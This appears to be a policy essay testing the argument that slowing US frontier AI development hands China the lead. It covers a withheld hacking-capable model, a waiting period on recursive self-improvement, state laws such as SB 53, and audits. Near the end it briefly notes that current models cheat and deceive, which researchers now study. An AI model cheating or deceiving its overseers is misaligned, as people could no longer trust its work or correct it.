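These cases can't show how often claims about a rival's lead are false, because people remember the ones that make good stories and nobody seems to have compiled a full list. Belfield concedes that he chose his cases as a warning, not to find out which mistake is more common. He suggests that British intelligence about rival navies before the First World War may have been accurate, and a reader pointed out that he takes little account of cases like 1949 in his lessons.

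The claims also differ. In 1957 Americans feared they were behind and wanted to catch up. In 2026 most agree that America is ahead, and the argument is about whether slowing down is too risky. The closest parallel is the atomic programme in 1944, when the leader could choose its pace but may not have realised it.

Governments ordered and paid for all of these weapons, so Kennedy could cancel the nuclear-powered bomber with one decision. Private companies build frontier AI, so an American official who learned that China was further behind than previously thought would still have to persuade or compel several companies to slow down.

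A rival's progress in AI is easier to check than the Soviet missile count was, at least once a company has released a model. Counting the missiles took four years, but outsiders could test Kimi K3 themselves. It is still about as hard as spotting a missile site was in 1959 to find out what Chinese laboratories are training now and what the government intends to do with it.

The facts about a rival's AI also change faster, because copying a model can take months, while copying the bomb took years. The officers found only one Soviet missile site in April 1960. More than a year passed before the official estimate matched their finding, which was still correct. If an estimate of China's AI took that long, it would describe models that their developers had already replaced.

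## How can a rival-lead claim be tested against a particular decision?

In 1960, anyone who doubted the missile gap could have asked where the Soviet missiles were. A senator can ask equally plain questions of anyone who says a measure would give China the lead in AI.

1. Which capability would China gain, and does it matter who has it first?
2. Which Chinese developer is close, and on which measure?
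3. How many months would this measure cost, and how would China gain them?
4. What else would protect the lead?
5. What finding would change your mind?
6. Do you support the other steps that your claim implies?

Questions 1 to 4 cover the argument's five premises. The other two test whether the speaker's view depends on evidence and whether they hold it when it is inconvenient.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, would answer some of these questions well. He thinks a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He says China already leads in open-weight models, because people downloaded Qwen three billion times in six months. He also explains how Amodei's plan could add to that lead. Amodei wants companies to be able to withdraw a faulty model, which is impossible once strangers have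 downloaded it, so such a rule might stop American companies from publishing their best models. But America would then lose users rather than months in the race to superintelligence, and if the rule covered only the few most capable models, American companies could still compete with Qwen using their other models.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, names both a rival and a measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index. The senator should then ask why the speaker chose that index. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one in the same month. Neither gap is measured in months, so neither shows whether America could delay without losing its lead.

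### How far ahead is far enough?

Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how big a lead would be enough for America to slow down. Amodei gave no number either when he wrote in September that the lead should be "as large as possible".

Suppose an adviser tells the president not to allow a pause because the American lead is only three months. He says the same thing when the lead grows to nine months, and again when it reaches three years. He could be right every time, but his advice evidently doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so he must have some other reason for it. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a "permanent cudgel" against any attempt to control the speed of AI.

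She also points out that America could get further ahead by speeding up its own AI development through recursive self-improvement, but it wanted the lead so that it could slow that development down.

Wanting as large a lead as possible isn't foolish in itself. Most people want more money too, but they know roughly what they would give up to get it. *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), an opinion article by a Republican congressman, appeared under a headline saying America must do "whatever it takes" to win. The summary beneath it adds that the race depends on "smart policy, not government control", so he would rather avoid at least one means of winning, government control.

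Qian thinks people struggle to say how large a lead would be enough because they are still shocked by DeepSeek's success and suspect that China has some advantage the benchmarks miss. The suspicion is reasonable, but they can still say how big that advantage might be. For any one decision, a sufficient lead is the sum of the months the measure would take off the lead, the months by which the lead might be overestimated, and the months America wants to have left at the end.

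If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, America's lead would shrink by at most a month and a half. Suppose the estimate of the lead could be three months too long, and officials want to reserve two months for repairing software. America would then need a lead of six and a half months, which is about its estimated lead. With the same margins, a six-month pause would require eleven months. Someone who thinks the estimate could be five months too long would require eight and a half months even for the short delay. They might be right, but the disagreement would then be about the error in the estimate, which people can investigate.

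### Chips, security and consistency

Amodei's November essay lists other ways to protect the lead. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, guard model weights and research secrets, and crack down on distillation. Amodei supports three bills, according to thezvi: the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, the Chip Security Act, aimed at smuggling, and the AI OVERWATCH Act.

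Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports and let Congress stop a sale by passing a joint resolution. Because a president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that the president wanted. A House committee approved the bill in January by 42 votes to 2, and members of both parties hope to put chip restrictions into the annual defence bill before the end of the year. A Commerce Department rule already requires licences for some shipments to foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies.

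The same government allows Nvidia to sell China the H200. Suppose such sales raised China's computing power by half. At 3.25 months per doubling, they would shorten the American lead by about 1.9 months, or by half as much if distillation closes half the gap. The lead would shrink by about the same amount if every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay. An official who approves the sales but says the delay helps China should be able to explain the difference. He could say that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so the sales have done little to shorten the lead so far. Or he could agree with Sacks that winning means getting the world to use American technology, but then he should judge the delay by whether it loses American companies customers, not by which country has the most capable model.

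Anthropic itself has been only partly consistent. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) credits Amodei with refusing to sell to companies based in China and with supporting export controls, which OpenAI no longer supports. It also discusses complaints that Anthropic puts a great deal of computing power into speeding up AI research, and that it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can support a law that slows everyone equally, but it will find it hard to stop before its rivals do.

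An inconsistent speaker may still be right about China. But the senator can infer from the inconsistency that the speaker either doesn't believe the danger is as great as they say or has another goal they haven't mentioned.

These alternatives also take time. An export ban passed this month does nothing about the chips already in Chinese data centres. Better security works sooner, but a company may have to slow down to achieve it, in which case it is not an alternative to slowing down. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to protect the model's weights, and OpenAI says its new security standards have delayed its research.

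Salib suggests another alternative, threatening to restrict trade with China unless it joins a mutual slowdown. This would suit someone who thinks the American lead is too short for the US to slow down alone. But it could damage the wider relationship between the two countries, and Beijing might race harder.

### Holding back a model that is good at hacking

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of its new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Suppose another American company finishes a model that finds software flaws much better than anything on sale, and proposes to give it only to vetted defenders for four months. A critic says this would let China take the lead.

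Being first matters for this capability, which supports the critic's argument. But America would have it first, because the company has already built the model, and the people who repair software would be using it from the first day.

The critic could name Moonshot or Zhipu as the close rival. The best measure would be a hacking test, such as the British one in which two Chinese models were four to seven months behind. A general index would be less useful, because a model can write excellent essays and still be poor at hacking.

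The critic will have most difficulty showing how many months of lead the delay would lose. The company's research continues during the four-month delay, and Chinese developers can't copy the new model until it goes on sale, so the delay may even widen the true gap, as ChinaTalk argues. Losing four months of sales of one model wouldn't leave the company with much less money for chips.

The plan does depend on security. A company that can't protect the weights from Chinese spies should fix that first, or at least shorten the wait.

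A critic who is open to evidence might agree to drop the objection if British testers found that Chinese models hadn't gained ground in hacking during the four months. The company should likewise promise to widen access before the four months are over if anyone can download a Chinese model that is just as good at finding flaws. Attackers would then have what they need, and a small hospital that isn't on the list of vetted defenders would be worse off for every week it waited.

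As for consistency, Washington has held back such models itself. It restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, then lifted the restrictions after the company added safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). Moonshot released K3 in July, but a ban of about two weeks is hard to blame for a model that must have taken much longer to build. Someone who defended that ban has already accepted that America can hold back a dangerous model without losing to China.

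So the claim about China fails as an argument against a delay of about four months, provided that defenders have access and the weights are secure. It becomes a good argument for release when a Chinese equivalent is about to appear.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In September Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that countries would negotiate. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles, and thought it "just at the edge of the possible" (translated from Spanish). His November version, the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build the next, would be an American law. Hot Air correctly objects that the law would bind only American laboratories. The September proposal would have slowed China too,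 but the November one would not, so it needs an answer to the argument about China.

The capability is automated AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". If a system reached that point, being first could matter more than it does for any other capability, because a small lead might grow by itself. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, which introduces a debate on the economics blog Noahpinion, calls this the biggest question about pacing.

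Critics can also name interested Chinese researchers. Hot Air cites "The Last AI Built by Humans", a paper in which 33 researchers from ByteDance, two universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory set out five stages towards AI that rewrites the methods used to improve its successors. The paper is good evidence that China wouldn't adopt the waiting period out of caution, but it is a road map, so it doesn't show how close the researchers are to building such AI.

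The cost of the wait is less than its length, because the company can still do research with its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *m* times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of *W* days, the company does *W* days of work at the old speed, when it could have done *m* × *W*. It then makes up the difference at the new speed, which leaves it behind schedule by

*W* × (1 − 1/*m*) days.

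The table gives this delay for each new model.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR found that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That figure covers all the help from AI, so a single new model probably less than doubles the pace. If each new model made research 1.5 times as fast and a company built two a year, a 90-day wait on each would set it back two months a year. At that rate, a lead of six and a half months would last a little over three years.

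If each model doubled the speed of research, the lead would fall from about 195 days to 150, then 105, then 60. By the fourth model, a Chinese laboratory could be using an equivalent after 60 days, while the American company was still waiting for its 90 days to end. These figures assume that China gets the same boost from each model and doesn't slow down for lack of American models to copy. Both assumptions favour China, which has far fewer chips to run AI researchers.

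That shortage also makes chip controls a better substitute here than in the hacking case, because running a thousand automated researchers takes a lot of computing power, which China can't download.

If the rule let a company sell its new model during the wait, a Chinese customer could use it for AI research through a reseller before the company could. To prevent this, the law would have to delay the sale as well, or at least block that kind of use.

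Opponents of the 90-day wait should change their minds if it sets developers back by only days and Chinese models stay half a year behind. Supporters should change theirs if a Chinese laboratory gets within about three months of the lead, or if evaluators find nothing during the wait. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version, and if its evaluators learn as much in that time as they would in 90 days, Congress has no reason to require the longer wait. An opponent who wants to sell China the chips for automated research is unlikely to be worried about who automates it first.

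The claim about China therefore does not justify rejecting a 60-day wait, or a 90-day wait for the next two or three models, but it does justify limiting the rest of the proposal. According to Hot Air's summary, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Congress should require that agency to measure the American lead before lengthening the wait, and to shorten the wait if the lead is nearly gone.

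### Overriding state safety laws and audits

Here the argument about China is used to remove an existing restraint. When Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, Amodei called the plan "far too blunt an instrument", as Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported in June 2025. He wanted a national transparency standard instead. The Senate rejected the ban, but Congress could still override state laws in a wider bill.

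California's SB 53 is a good test because it stands in the way of such a bill and deals directly with frontier models. According to Anthropic, which endorsed it, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and pay fines if they break their commitments.

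It is hard to say which capability China would gain from this law. None of its duties stops a company from building anything. An opponent could name a Chinese developer as before, and could fairly say that Moonshot doesn't answer to California. But Anthropic says the law would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already do. If so, repealing it would save them almost no time. Anthropic's claim isn't enough evidence on its own, because the company might understate the burden of a rule that hurts a competitor more. But Scott Alexander's estimates also implied a short delay, between three days and two weeks.

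The better argument for overriding state laws is that if each of the fifty states could halt a training run, the most cautious one would set the pace for the whole country, and the delays could add up to months. This is a real problem, and a national rule could deal with it. But the argument supports having one national regulator with the power to halt training, rather than having no such regulator.

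Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Kasanmascheff reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House draft, takes a similar approach and would generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well. Anthropic has been less clear in private. A leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden a significant amount of state law, thezvi reports. Hot Air adds that Anthropic's sample legislation sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ training operations, while California and New York set it at 10²⁶ and today's best models use about 10²⁷. If this is right, the duties would also fall on much smaller companies, which would have good reason to complain about the paperwork. But companies that far from the frontier aren't the ones keeping America ahead of China.

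Audits need a separate answer, because under Amodei's proposal the government could block a model that failed one. But the regulator would decide that after seeing the auditor's findings, and could then consider how many months the repair would take and how close China was. An opponent worried about an endless wait could ask for a deadline on the decision, which would be a much smaller change than abolishing the audit.

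An audit could also help China without delaying anyone. Evaluators with employee-like access learn secrets, and each one is another person for a spy to approach. thezvi says companies have been reluctant to give evaluators quite as much access as they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Security checks on the evaluators would reduce the risk of spying, as they do for employees.

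A company that lost two months to a state law could change the verdict by showing the dates and naming the model, the legal duty, and the work its engineers had to stop. To be consistent, the opponent should also say whether Washington was wrong to block Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks in June. That block lasted about as long as the longest delay implied by Alexander's estimates.

On this evidence, the race with China doesn't justify overriding SB 53 or refusing audits, but it could justify a single federal power to stop training in place of several conflicting state ones.

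### Can a government wait for the answers?

A Chinese laboratory may have a model that nobody outside has seen. Noahpinion calls it "incredibly reasonable" to worry that Chinese companies would overtake American ones if the Americans slowed down, and puts America ahead "only just barely". A margin for error can allow for a secret model, but the margin needs a limit. Even a secret project needs chips, and outsiders have some idea of how many China has. If China could be hiding an advantage of any size, it could already be ahead. In that case America would have no lead to protect, and better intelligence would help it more than cancelling a six-week delay.

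Evidence can also arrive too late, as it did for the missile gap. But the senator is asking for a best guess, not proof. Even an estimate as vague as "the lead is between two and five months" is precise enough to reject a six-month pause and allow a six-week one. A government can also start a short delay, name the Chinese result that would end it, and check for it every month.

This works less well for irreversible mistakes. If a few weeks could decide who controls the world's most powerful technology, a government might reasonably refuse to risk them on a guess. The speaker should then explain why this moment is decisive, because people have been saying "every month counts" for some time. Supporters of a delay can also point to irreversible mistakes, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet.

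People who argue for slowing down also have to pass the same test, by saying what the extra time is for and how much of it they need. Amodei accepts this. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models were so simple that studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how that happens and try to prevent it.

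He is less clear about how much extra time is needed. He says that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but not why it should be a year or two instead of four months, or which problems researchers would solve in that time. thezvi complains that he also doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. People who want a permanent ban on superintelligence have a harder task, since no lead is long enough to cover it. They have to show that China would join, or that the danger is so great that America should stop even if China doesn't.

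Anthropic comes closer to a proper answer with its six-week delay. The company has said the delay is meant to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and more than 100 people are moving to safety work. But it hasn't said publicly how much progress by January would be enough to end the delay. Unless it does, it will struggle to justify another six weeks to anyone worried about China.
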